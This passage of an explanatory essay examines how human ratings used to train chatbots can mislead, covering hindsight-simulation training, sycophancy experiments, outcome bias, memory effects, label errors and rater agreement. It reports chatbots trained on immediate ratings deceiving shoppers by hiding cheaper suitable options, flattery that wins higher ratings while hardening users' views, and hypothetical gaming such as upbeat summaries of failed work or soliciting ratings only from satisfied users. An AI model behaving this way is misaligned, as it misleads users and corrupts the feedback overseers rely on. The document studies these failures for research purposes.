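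A further result concerns how far ahead the rater needs to see. When comparing two chatbots, stopping after $N$ steps changes the estimated difference in utility by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 when $N$ is 0, as in ordinary RLHF, about 1.1 when $N$ is 20 and about 0.05 when $N$ is 50. With enough hindsight, ratings should therefore come very close to those of someone who could see all the consequences. However, the proof assumes that people correctly judge whatever they have seen, apart from the random noise in the Bradley-Terry formula. Psychologists have good evidence against that assumption, and this evidence is the main reason to hesitate before making every rater wait.

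### Training on simulated consequences

Real consequences can take months, and it would be unethical to let raters suffer the bad ones for the sake of training data. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) therefore simulates them:

1. A chatbot advises a customer, who may be a person or another AI model.
2. The customer decides what to buy, if anything.
3. A world model simulates the outcome, such as whether the purchase meets the customer's requirement.
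4. A rater sees the conversation and its outcome, and compares them with a second conversation and its outcome.
5. Training uses these preferences in the same way as ordinary RLHF.

The language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, the rater and the world model during training, and no people took part. The chatbots, which were smaller Llama models, gave advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each case had three options, each with a price and eight features that could be present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot's prompt listed the features, but the customer could learn about them only by asking.

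This set-up allowed Liang and colleagues to calculate the true utility of each decision. It was 0 if the customer bought nothing, -1 if the purchase did not meet the requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. Paying $1,860 for a television when a suitable one cost $1,438 scored 0.77.

The table shows the shopping results for the chatbot based on Llama-2-7B. PPO is the standard RLHF algorithm, and DPO here trains on a fixed set of preferences instead of new answers written during training.

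| Training | Average satisfaction (-1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | -0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight ratings | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | -0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight ratings | 0.41 | 0.18 |

When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction was near its maximum, yet the average customer would have been better off buying nothing. The gap between satisfaction and true utility was wider with PPO than with DPO, possibly because a chatbot trained with PPO keeps trying new answers and so finds more that the reward model scores highly. For restaurants and courses too, training on immediate ratings raised immediate satisfaction and lowered true utility, while training on hindsight ratings raised true utility.

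The world model's quality mattered less than one might expect. When the small chatbot's own underlying model simulated the outcomes, its simulations were less accurate, but true utility with PPO was still 0.12. Hindsight ratings also had modest effects outside shopping. On the hallucination tests in TrustLLM, a benchmark of trustworthiness, a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained only on shopping averaged 0.50 with hindsight ratings and 0.43 with immediate ratings, compared with 0.44 for the original model.

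Hindsight ratings still left some incentive to mislead. In most of the experiments, raters had only partial hindsight, meaning they learned how the chosen item turned out but nothing about the others. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot recommended one for $950 and described it as the only suitable option, although its prompt listed another for $770. The customer got adjustable racks and had no reason to complain, and by the formula above, the true utility was 0.81. To notice the problem, a rater would have needed information about the option not chosen, which Liang and colleagues call oracle hindsight.

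### What 200 shoppers thought

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each use one of two versions of a shopping chatbot based on Llama-3-8B. One version was trained with RLHF on immediate ratings and the other with RLHS on partial hindsight. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used the RLHF version and ten used the RLHS version. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and chose which questions to ask the chatbot, whose replies had been prepared in advance. After deciding whether to buy, they rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the item met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, and a return counted as regret.

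| Chatbot | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | True utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 3.74 | 2.65 | -0.16 | 0.64 |
| RLHS | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were nearly identical, with the worse chatbot, the one trained with RLHF, slightly ahead. A developer who saw only these ratings would have had no reason to prefer RLHS. Once people knew what they had bought, the RLHF chatbot's average rating fell by more than a point, while the RLHS chatbot's barely changed.

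People who gave the RLHS chatbot higher immediate ratings tended to have higher true utility, but for the RLHF chatbot there was no significant relationship between the two. It seems that people can judge advice reasonably well on the spot if the adviser is truthful, but that training on those judgements can make the adviser untruthful. Immediate ratings that worked well for an early version of a chatbot may therefore stop working for a later one.

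This is good evidence that the two kinds of training produce different chatbots, but much remains untested. The 200 people evaluated finished chatbots, and none of their ratings went into training. To check the artificial rater, Liang and colleagues took ten scenarios and asked 30 people per scenario which of two shops' chatbots they preferred. Llama's preference matched the majority in all ten, and its buying decisions matched people's 95% of the time. But a majority vote hides the disagreement that real training data would contain, and ten simple shopping scenarios are a small sample. The check also seems to have covered only preferences formed before people learned the outcome, so we don't know how closely Llama's hindsight ratings resemble human ones.

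The simulated outcomes were also unusually simple. Whether a television has 8K resolution is a single fact, and the chatbot's prompt usually contained it. Someone who asks whether to leave a job may not know for years whether the advice was good, and no world model has been shown to predict the result. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, multi-stage processes would need more adaptive simulation. Participants also spent none of their own money, so real buyers might have reacted more strongly to a bad purchase.

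### Ratings from real users

Outside experiments, most people who rate a chatbot click a thumbs up or down during or soon after a conversation. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) analysed over 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated this way between late 2024 and late 2025. They used an AI classifier to look for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For instance, a chatbot might confirm a user's suspicion that colleagues are spying on them, call the user's partner "toxic", or write an emotional message that the user sends unchanged.

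The classifier flagged conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion. It also checked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. The table compares the share of thumbs-up ratings in each group with the average for all rated conversations.

| What the conversation could distort | Risk of distortion | Signs that it happened |
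|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

The pattern for actions resembles the one in the shopping study. People liked a chatbot that made decisions for them, but disliked the conversations in which they regretted the result. However, part of this pattern comes from how the classifier worked. It counted expressions of regret as signs that distortion had happened, and someone who has just told a chatbot that its advice was a mistake is unlikely to give a thumbs up. The data also do not show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

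Waiting to collect ratings helps only if the consequences become visible to the rater, which is less likely when the consequence is a false belief. Users who had adopted a false belief were still more likely than average to click the thumbs up, presumably because they did not know it was false. While someone who buys the wrong television finds out when it arrives, a person who wrongly believes that their neighbours are conspiring against them may never find out, so their hindsight rating could be as favourable as their immediate one.

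*Who's in Charge?* also includes a better-known sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, which Sharma and colleagues used to estimate how common these patterns are. The findings about ratings do not come from this sample. A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of the conversations and signs of regretted actions in 0.018%. Some of the users had sent messages drafted by the chatbot and then written that "it wasn't me". These percentages do not apply to the rated conversations, because people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are not typical users and may do so more often when something has gone wrong.

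Another test in the same paper gives mixed evidence on whether training on thumbs makes a chatbot worse in these respects. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that tended to elicit risky answers, generated 32 answers to each, and had a preference model (a reward model, trained here to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers) pick the best. Picking from more answers neither raised nor lowered the share of risky ones by much. So the preference model had not simply learned the preference for risky answers seen in the thumbs data, though it did not correct for it either. The prompts were unrealistic by design and the automatic grader was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect in either direction.

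### A preference for flattery

The thumbs data are observational, so users who received risky answers may have differed from other users in many ways. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* by randomly choosing who received sycophantic answers, which flatter users or agree with them too much. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because of this fault.

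The three experiments, published in *Science*, had 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict with someone they knew and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either affirmed what they had done or did not. In the other two, people imagined themselves in a conflict where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, and then read a single reply.

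People rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. Where the experiments compared them, people also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. But the flattery made them more convinced that they were right, by 25% in the live chats and by 43% and 62% in the imagined conflicts. It also made them 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When people in the imagined conflicts wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

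This comes close to showing directly that an answer can earn a higher immediate rating while changing what the user plans to do next, probably for the worse. It also shows why an expert might rate the answer differently from the user. The user's judgement of the situation had shifted along with the rating, so asking the same person to think harder might not have helped. In one experiment, people who believed an AI had written a reply rated it lower than people who believed a human had, but the flattery influenced both groups about equally.

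Still, Cheng and colleagues did not collect hindsight ratings by, for example, asking people a month later whether the friendship had survived and what they now thought of the advice. The experiments also compared approval only with disapproval, because people tended to read attempts at neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference in ratings could therefore reflect dislike of criticism more than liking for flattery. Either preference would be a problem for training, because a reward model would learn to give criticism low scores.

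### Good decisions with bad outcomes

The evidence so far favours waiting, but knowing the consequences can also make a rater less fair. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to read descriptions of medical decisions and rate the quality of the thinking behind each, from -3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that stopped him from working. Bypass surgery would relieve the pain and extend his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His doctor decided to go ahead.

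The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and -0.05 when the man died. The doctor had the same information and made the same choice in both versions, so the 0.90 difference is outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out even when the result is no evidence about its quality. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven were biased too.

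A later experiment used gambles with known odds. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from -30 to 30, people rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and -6.5 when he lost. Even when he took the safe $200, people rated his choice higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3). Showing raters the untaken options, as oracle hindsight does, would have exposed the chatbot that hid the cheaper dishwasher, but it could also make raters punish sensible advice because an alternative happened to do better.

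Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the surgery case with 692 people. Each person saw only one outcome, as a rater of a chatbot's advice normally would. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Most participants thought the outcome should count, but the bias was also present among the few who said people should ignore it. Telling raters to judge only the advice may therefore fail, because some will disagree with the instruction and others will be unable to follow it.

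A related problem is hindsight bias, the tendency to think, after learning what happened, that it was more likely all along. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 2003 reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff found that people who knew an outcome gave it a higher probability and were largely unaware that the knowledge had influenced them. A rater with this bias might mark a chatbot down for not warning of a problem that nobody could have expected. The evidence for hindsight bias is less secure than for outcome bias. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in the replication database of the open-science organisation FORRT, lists two failed replications of the 1975 paper and one successful one, which included a study of 890 people.

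The two biases can add up. In the surgery case, participants' ratings changed with the outcome even though they knew the risk of death was 8%. A rater who has to estimate the risk after a death can overestimate how foreseeable it was, and then also judge the doctor more harshly because the patient died.

However, judging a decision by its outcome is often reasonable. Baron and Hershey note that a bad result is evidence when the decision-maker may have known something the judge does not. In the shopping experiments, the chatbot's prompt listed the features, which the customer could not see, so a television without 8K resolution was strong evidence that the chatbot had given a false answer. In the surgery case, the participants knew everything the doctor knew, so they learned nothing about the decision from the death. Hindsight ratings should therefore be most useful when a system has information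 its rater lacks and most misleading when the result depends on chance, though a lot of real advice falls somewhere in between.

### When good advice fails 30% of the time

Suppose a washing machine will not drain. One chatbot suggests cleaning the filter, which works 70% of the time, and another suggests replacing the hose, which works 50% of the time. If one user tries each suggestion and the ratings depend only on whether it worked, the better advice gets the higher rating in 35% of comparisons (0.7 × 0.5) and the lower rating in 15% (0.3 × 0.5). The other half are ties. So when the outcomes differ, the worse advice gets the higher rating 30% of the time.

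The standard reply is that training uses many ratings. If 100 users try each piece of advice, cleaning the filter is expected to succeed 70 times and the other advice 50 times, and the chance that cleaning the filter doesn't succeed more often is well under 1%. A reward model that learns from many similar answers averages their ratings in much the same way, because its input doesn't include how each case turned out.

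Averaging many ratings removes luck but not bias. Suppose raters know that cleaning the filter fixes the machine 70% of the time. Without knowing the result, they would rate that advice 4.2 out of 5. They would give 4.0 to the advice to call a technician, who always fixes the machine but charges $150. Once they know the result, they rate the filter advice 4.5 when it works and 2.5 when it fails. The average is 0.7 × 4.5 + 0.3 × 2.5, or 3.9, which is below the technician's 4.0. More ratings would make the 3.9 more precise but no closer to 4.2, so the chatbot would learn to send everyone to a technician.

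Some effects of outcomes, though, disappear when ratings are averaged. If the same raters gave 3.5 after a failure instead of 2.5, the average would be exactly 4.2. Each rating would still be unfair, since the advice was equally good either way, but the unfairness would cancel out. Training suffers when raters penalize failure out of proportion to how much they reward success. The psychology experiments cannot show whether people do this because, as Aiyer and colleagues point out, neither their study nor the original included a group that rated the decision without knowing the outcome. Adding such a group would be cheap, and we would learn more from it about the risks of hindsight ratings than from another demonstration that outcome bias exists.

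Hindsight ratings can also miss rare disasters. If a piece of medical advice kills one user in 10,000, 1,000 hindsight ratings have a 90% chance of including no deaths. The advice will then look excellent, and a cautious rater who had considered the risk beforehand would have given a more accurate rating. For dangers like this, it may be better to collect ratings before the consequences are known.

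Simulation has an advantage over real life because a world model can produce many outcomes for the same conversation. A rater could see that the filter advice worked in seven of ten simulated cases and judge it on that record instead of a single result. In principle, simulations could also include the rare deaths, provided the world model covered them. Simulated outcomes are also available immediately. A rater who waits for real ones has to rely on memory, and by then training may have changed the policy.

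An easier option is to ask the same person before and after they see the consequences, as the study of 200 shoppers did, and keep both ratings. The difference between them can suggest whether a chatbot raised false hopes, which neither rating shows alone. If a chatbot accurately says that the filter advice works about 70% of the time, some users will be disappointed and others relieved, but the average rating should stay roughly level unless outcome bias shifts it. If the chatbot instead promises a certain fix, ratings will start higher and fall on average once people learn the outcome. The RLHS chatbot's average went from 3.69 to 3.71 and the RLHF chatbot's from 3.74 to 2.65, as one would expect if only the RLHF chatbot had been raising false hopes.

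## What is lost when ratings are made from memory or poorly recorded?

Comparing a user's opinions before and after they follow a chatbot's advice only works if somebody records the earlier opinion at the time, and often nobody does. Some people write down a judgement days after forming it, when it may have changed in their memory. Some databases keep a person's choice without the reasons, so the choice can have several explanations. Other people never give a rating at all, and if they differ from those who do, even a very large set of ratings can mislead.

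### Judgements written down late

Managers often appraise staff weeks or months after seeing their work, so psychologists studied delayed ratings long before chatbots existed. In *Effect of purpose of observation on accuracy of immediate and delayed performance*, 182 people watched videotaped lectures, either to appraise the lecturers or to learn the material, and rated the lecturers immediately or 1, 3 or 7 days later. Both the delay and the reason for watching affected the accuracy of the ratings. Paid annotators resemble the people who watched to appraise, whereas ordinary chatbot users are focused on whatever they asked about.

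Later events can also influence a remembered judgement. In *Effects of Subsequent Performance on Evaluations of Previous Performance*, 183 people watched an average lecture followed by either two good ones or two poor ones. When they rated the lectures after a delay, they rated the average one higher if good lectures had followed it than if poor ones had. Something similar could happen if a user rates Monday's conversation on Friday, having used a better version of the chatbot in between. The rating of Monday's model would then partly reflect the newer model's quality, and the time stamp on the click would not show this.

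Delay does not always make ratings worse, though. *Systematic Distortions in Memory-Based Behavior Ratings and Performance Evaluations* (1986) reports that delayed ratings were more accurate than immediate ones. It attributes this to people forgetting details and relying on a general impression, which can preserve more of the relevant information than of the irrelevant detail. If that is right, raters can probably wait longer to give an overall score than to comment on one step of a task, because assigning credit to individual steps depends on the details people forget.

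### The worst moment and the last one

Kahneman et al. (1993), in *When More Pain is Preferred to Less*, describe an experiment in which people continuously reported their feelings while watching short films, some of them very unpleasant. Each film had two versions, one three times as long as the other. People's overall ratings afterwards were close to a weighted average of their most intense moment and their final one, and the film's length made no separate difference.

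Redelmeier and Kahneman found a similar pattern in hospital patients in 1996. They asked 154 people having a colonoscopy and 133 having a lithotripsy, which breaks up hardened masses such as kidney stones, to point to a pain scale every minute (Shadmehr, 2013). Patients' later judgements of total pain were strongly related to their pain at the worst moment and during the last three minutes. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier et al., 2003) reports a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half, the doctor briefly left the tip of the instrument in place at the end, which added mild discomfort. These patients had a less painful ending and remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant, even though it had lasted longer.

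Suppose a user works with a coding assistant for an hour and notes their frustration every ten minutes on a scale from 0 to 10. The notes are 2, 2, 7, 2, 2 and 6 in one session, an average of 3.5, and 5, 5, 7, 5, 5 and 1 in another, an average of 4.7. If the user's memory of a session averages the highest and last notes, they remember the first as 6.5 and the second as 4, and so prefer the second, although it was more frustrating overall. Training on such ratings would reward an assistant for finishing pleasantly, perhaps with a cheerful summary of work that went badly.

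None of these experiments involved AI, so it is unclear how strong the peak-end effect would be in practice. Unlike pain, a coding session leaves a transcript to reread and a program to run. The end of a task also deserves extra weight if that is when the user learns whether the program works. The effect is therefore a bigger worry for questions such as "How satisfied were you?" than for questions about a finished product. Rereading the transcript shows what the assistant did, but not what the user thought at the time.

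Notes made along the way could help raters who would otherwise rely on memory. *The Effect of Diary-Keeping on Performance Appraisal Rating Levels* compared people who kept a diary about a teacher's performance, people who filled in a rating scale every week, and a control group. The diary-keepers gave the highest final ratings and the control group the lowest, and the difference was statistically significant on six of nine dimensions. The researchers suspected that diaries made the ratings more accurate, but the results would fit just as well if diaries made raters more lenient. An AI developer could test this by planting known errors in some sessions and checking whether raters who keep notes catch more of them. When notes are impractical, developers can at least ask raters when they made up their minds, as Zhu and colleagues asked experts how late they had taken over from a self-driving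 car.

### When 60 out of 100 people prefer A

Suppose 100 people compare the two kettle answers and 60 pick A. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this into a reward gap of ln(60/40), or about 0.41. But there could be two stable groups, with 60 people who always prefer A and 40 who always prefer B. Or everyone could be wavering, with a 60% chance of picking A on any given day. Asking everyone again would separate these cases:

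| | Two stable groups | Everyone wavers |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for A, first time | 60 | About 60 |
| Votes for A, second time | 60 | About 60 |
| People who make the same choice twice | 100 | About 52 |

The 52 comes from 0.6² + 0.4². The totals are the same in both columns, so a developer needs to know who cast each vote and to have the same people vote on the same item twice to tell the two cases apart. If the groups are stable, a chatbot trained to write answers like A would reliably disappoint 40 people, who may have needs that the developer should find out about. If everyone wavers, the two answers are about equally good.

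Real raters fall somewhere in between. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. If the kettle raters were equally consistent, a third of them might never change their minds while the rest each pick A 60% of the time. Or two-thirds might pick A 80% of the time while the rest pick B 80% of the time. Both patterns give 60 votes for A and 68% consistency, so even two votes per person would not be enough to distinguish them.

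Rater IDs are useful even without exact repeats if each person rates many similar items. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used the IDs in the Community Alignment dataset to estimate how preferences varied from person to person. Most raters preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Without IDs, the data would have shown only that raters usually chose lists.

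### Mistakes that raters do not correct

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters notice when the record of their choice is wrong. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some of the choices, a new page showed the answer they had selected and asked them to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page showed the other answer instead. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap "choice blindness" and had earlier demonstrated it with photographs of faces.

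People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). One rater had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The rater then praised the swapped answer as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

At least some of the choices behind the 91% figure still had meaning. Wu used AI models to sort the 200 explanations. In 42 of them, people described the swapped answer, but in 69 they described the answer they had really chosen, so part of their original judgement had survived. Another 71 were too vague to classify. Nine people never objected during the task but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, so some raters may have noticed and not bothered to complain. The page also showed only one answer, with no A or B label, which made the swap harder to spot than it would be on a site that keeps both answers on screen.

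The experiment is better evidence that developers cannot rely on raters to catch recording errors. Such errors do happen. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, and people found it only by manual inspection months after the dataset's release. (UltraFeedback's ratings come from an AI model, but a similar bug could just as easily affect human ones.)

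Wu also trained reward models on data with deliberately reversed preferences. With 10% of the labels reversed, a small model's accuracy at predicting held-out choices fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which few developers would notice. The average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of the labels were wrong. For a larger model, the gap halved at about 33%. When Wu reversed half of the labels and used the resulting reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers, the picks were no better than random, although the reward model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. These experiments show how much damage wrong labels would do. Neither they nor the human experiment can show how common wrong labels are, because Wu created all of the errors.

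Written reasons might make errors easier to catch, because they give anyone who checks the data something to compare with the label. Wu ran a version of the swap test on 15 AI models that judge answers, telling each one that it had preferred the answer it had rejected. Nine of them almost always objected if their original reasoning was still in the conversation. One of the nine, DeepSeek-R1, accepted 1.5% of the false claims when its reasoning was included and 51.7% when the conversation contained only its choice. However, removing the reasoning made only four of the 15 models significantly easier to fool, and nobody has run the equivalent test on people.

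### What public datasets keep

Public preference datasets differ a great deal in how much they record about each choice:

| Dataset | Size | Recorded besides the choice |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | About 169,000 pairs of conversations | Nothing about the rater or the reasons |
| Chatbot Arena Conversations | 33,000 votes | Which user cast each vote |
| PRISM | 8,011 conversations, 1,396 raters | Raters' backgrounds, such as where they were born |
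| Community Alignment | Many conversations per rater | Rater IDs, and written reasons for some choices |
| MultiPref | 5,323 prompts, 227 raters | Rater IDs and expertise, strength, preferences by criterion, reasons, time taken |

MultiPref has four ratings of each pair of responses, from people with different levels of expertise. These ratings show how much people differ, but not whether each person would make the same choice again.

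The context of a rating also includes the setting in which it was made. Movva and colleagues compared several datasets and found that flippant jokes made an answer more likely to win on Reddit and LMArena, a public website where visitors vote on answers from anonymous models. In HH-RLHF, jokes made an answer less likely to win. Developers often merge such datasets for training. If they do not record where each preference came from, a real difference between audiences looks like random disagreement about jokes.

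### Working out the reasons afterwards

Researchers have tried to recover missing reasons from the choices themselves. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) use a language model to suggest rules that would explain the choice in each pair of answers, such as "select the more polite output". Their program then groups similar rules, keeps one from each group, and tests how well each remaining rule predicts the choices in the whole dataset. The best rules form a short list, called a constitution. The researchers check this list by asking a language model to use it to reproduce the original choices.

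The hardest test used human preferences that the researchers had reversed, so that a language model's ordinary judgement would be wrong. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution, and with 66% of choices it had not seen when given a constitution derived from 65 examples. On the original preferences, the constitution did not improve agreement because GPT-4o already shared most of them. The constitution's rules could still be informative, and some favoured wordy or redundant answers.

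Movva and colleagues train a small neural network to describe how the two answers in each pair differ, using 32 features, of which about four apply to a typical pair. A language model names each feature, such as "uses emojis", and a statistical model estimates how much each one affects the choice when the answers are equally long. On a measure of prediction where guessing scores 0.5, the features scored 0.672 on average and an ordinary reward model scored 0.766. The readable features therefore improved on guessing by roughly two-thirds as much as the reward model did.

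A method can predict a rater's choice without identifying the reason for it, so Movva and colleagues compared the features the method found with the raters' written explanations in Community Alignment. In 60.4% of 5,000 cases, the explanation matched at least one of the features found in that pair. When they substituted features that did not apply to the pair, 33.3% still matched, so some of the matches were luck. The explanations are also an imperfect standard, since Wu's raters readily explained choices they had not made.

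The inferred reasons can still be good enough to clean a dataset. On LMArena, refusing a request cut an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the strongest examples tended to involve refusals of harmful requests. Movva and colleagues reversed the preference in 1,000 of these examples and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% for a model trained on the original votes, and its overall performance did not suffer.

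Both methods have blind spots:

- They find correlations. Findeis and colleagues point out that several different constitutions may fit the same choices equally well.
- They can misread a reason that depends on the question. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability cut an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. Movva and colleagues put this down mainly to sustainability being irrelevant to the questions, and not to raters' opposing it.
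- They cannot find a preference that the answers gave no chance to express. If neither kettle answer mentions rinsing, no analysis of the votes will show that people want to be told to rinse.
- Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, because their features are unlikely to capture correctness. "B is wrong" is one of the most useful reasons a rater can give, and their method would probably miss it.

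Recording what raters read doesn't show how they reacted to it either. In an example from *Tracing How Annotators Think*, a rater comparing answers about beef patties lingered on a bizarre remark about mayonnaise being used as a weapon, then chose the answer that contained it. The record showed that the rater had paid attention to the remark, but not whether it had amused them or put them off.

### Response time as a measure of strength

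Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a standard psychological model of why strong preferences tend to go with fast decisions, in which evidence for A or B builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold $a$ in one direction. If $r$ is the difference in reward between A and B, the model gives

$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2ar}}, \qquad \text{average decision time} = \frac{a\tanh(ar)}{r}$$

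The first formula is Bradley-Terry again, apart from the scale. With $a$ set to 1 and time in arbitrary units, the results are:

| Strength of preference, $r$ | Chance of choosing A | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

As preference strength rises from 2 to 3, the choices barely change but the decision time falls by almost a third. Timing should therefore add the most information when preferences are strong, and *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) reaches the same conclusion from theory and simulations. Timing could even help explain the 60 votes out of 100, because two groups with opposite preferences of strength 2 would produce almost the same total as a crowd of wavering raters but would decide about twice as fast. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference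 Modeling* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a model cannot reliably adapt to new types of rater from their choices alone, but can if it also has their response times.

Most of the encouraging evidence comes from simulations that assume the psychological model is correct. Sawarni and colleagues used real images and prompts but generated the choices and response times from the model. The 2024 work on linear bandits fitted the model to real people's choices and response times from three datasets, then simulated new decisions.

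Kaufmann and colleagues found that real response times from MultiPref were no use as a measure of preference strength. Collecting more information from raters had probably spoiled the timing, because the recorded times included stating how strong the preference was, judging separate criteria and writing a justification. An interface could avoid this problem by logging when the rater makes the choice, before the other questions appear. Differences in reading time would still affect the recorded times, as would online workers stopping to check their phones.

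Agreement between raters worked much better than response time. Kaufmann and colleagues treated a preference as stronger when more of the four raters shared it. This raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points and matched the ordinary method with about 30% fewer pairs. Using raters' own statements that a preference was clear or slight raised the score by 0.6 points, too little to distinguish from chance. But having four raters judge each pair costs far more than using a timer.

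### Ratings that nobody gives

Some judgements are lost because developers discard them. Suppose 200 people compare the kettle answers: 60 prefer A, 40 prefer B and 100 see no difference. A database that drops ties will show a 60% majority for A, although only 30% of people preferred it. Kaufmann and colleagues also dropped ties, and suggest that future work could use them as evidence of a small difference. Quality checks remove ratings as well. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of 972 judgements for reasons such as incomplete answers and failed attention checks. This is sensible, but it can bias the data if, for instance, people who find both answers useless are more likely to stop paying attention.

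Far more ratings are missing because users never click. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot and 800 are satisfied. If 2% of the satisfied users and 10% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating, there will be 16 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down. The approval rate will look like 44% when it is 80%, and a million users would give the same 44%. Losing good and bad ratings at the same rate only weakens the training signal, as in Raj's calculations for late ratings that never arrive, but the signal is wrong when people's opinions affect whether they rate.

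Comparisons between chatbots are still valid as long as the same kinds of people respond at the same rates. But a chatbot can change who responds. Suppose a second chatbot satisfies only 700 of its 1,000 users but asks for a rating at the end of successful conversations, so that 4% of satisfied users click instead of 2%. It gets 28 thumbs up and 30 thumbs down, or 48% approval, and appears better than the first. Training on these ratings could reward the chatbot for asking satisfied users to rate it, even if its answers don't improve.

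If the developer knows how likely each group is to respond, weighting can correct the totals. Each thumbs up from the first chatbot's users stands for 1/0.02, or 50 people, and each thumbs down for 1/0.10, or 10 people. The weighted totals are 800 and 200, which are correct. The developer cannot learn these response rates from clicks alone, but could estimate them by picking a few hundred users at random, asking each directly, and following up until nearly all have answered. Recording who saw the rating buttons and ignored them also helps, since their silence means something different from that of people who never saw the buttons. Neither step reaches people who stopped using the chatbot after bad advice, unless the developer has some other way to contact them.

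## How reliable are subjective ratings?

Even if every chatbot user left a rating, the ratings would be useful only if they reflected something stable about the answers or the people judging them. Developers usually check this by measuring how often different people give the same rating, and occasionally by asking the same person twice, but both checks can be misleading.

### Agreement and chance

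Suppose two raters label 100 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe:

| | Rater 2: safe | Rater 2: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: safe | 90 | 4 |
| Rater 1: unsafe | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 92 answers, which sounds excellent. But each of them calls 94% of the answers safe, so they would agree about 89% of the time (0.94² + 0.06²) even if they handed out their labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

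$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In the example, kappa is (0.92 - 0.887)/(1 - 0.887), or 0.29. Between them, the raters flagged ten answers as unsafe but agreed on only two, so their ratings are not much use for finding unsafe answers. If each rater had labeled half the answers unsafe and they had still agreed on 92, kappa would have been 0.84.

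Raters can agree on almost every item and still have a kappa near zero. For *PairPref* (2026), a test of when chatbots should use what they remember about a user, two people checked the test items. They agreed 99.25% of the time on whether a remembered preference applied to a situation, with a kappa of 0.985. On another check they agreed 97.75% of the time, but kappa was -0.010 because nearly every item passed and chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement. The items included too few failures to show whether the raters could recognise one, so a low kappa of this kind doesn't prove that they were careless. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow their developers' written rules, had the same problem because most of the answers complied, so it compared kappas with each other and put little weight on their absolute size.

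A high kappa can be just as misleading. Suppose two raters judge whether 100 answers are accurate, and both label an answer accurate only if it has a citation. Half of the answers have one. The raters agree every time, so their kappa is 1. But if 30 of the 50 answers with citations are accurate, and so are 30 of the 50 without, the raters' labels match the truth half the time. Chance would give the same result, so their kappa with the truth is 0. Someone would have to check the facts to discover this, because the raters' agreement doesn't show whether they are right.

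### How often raters agree

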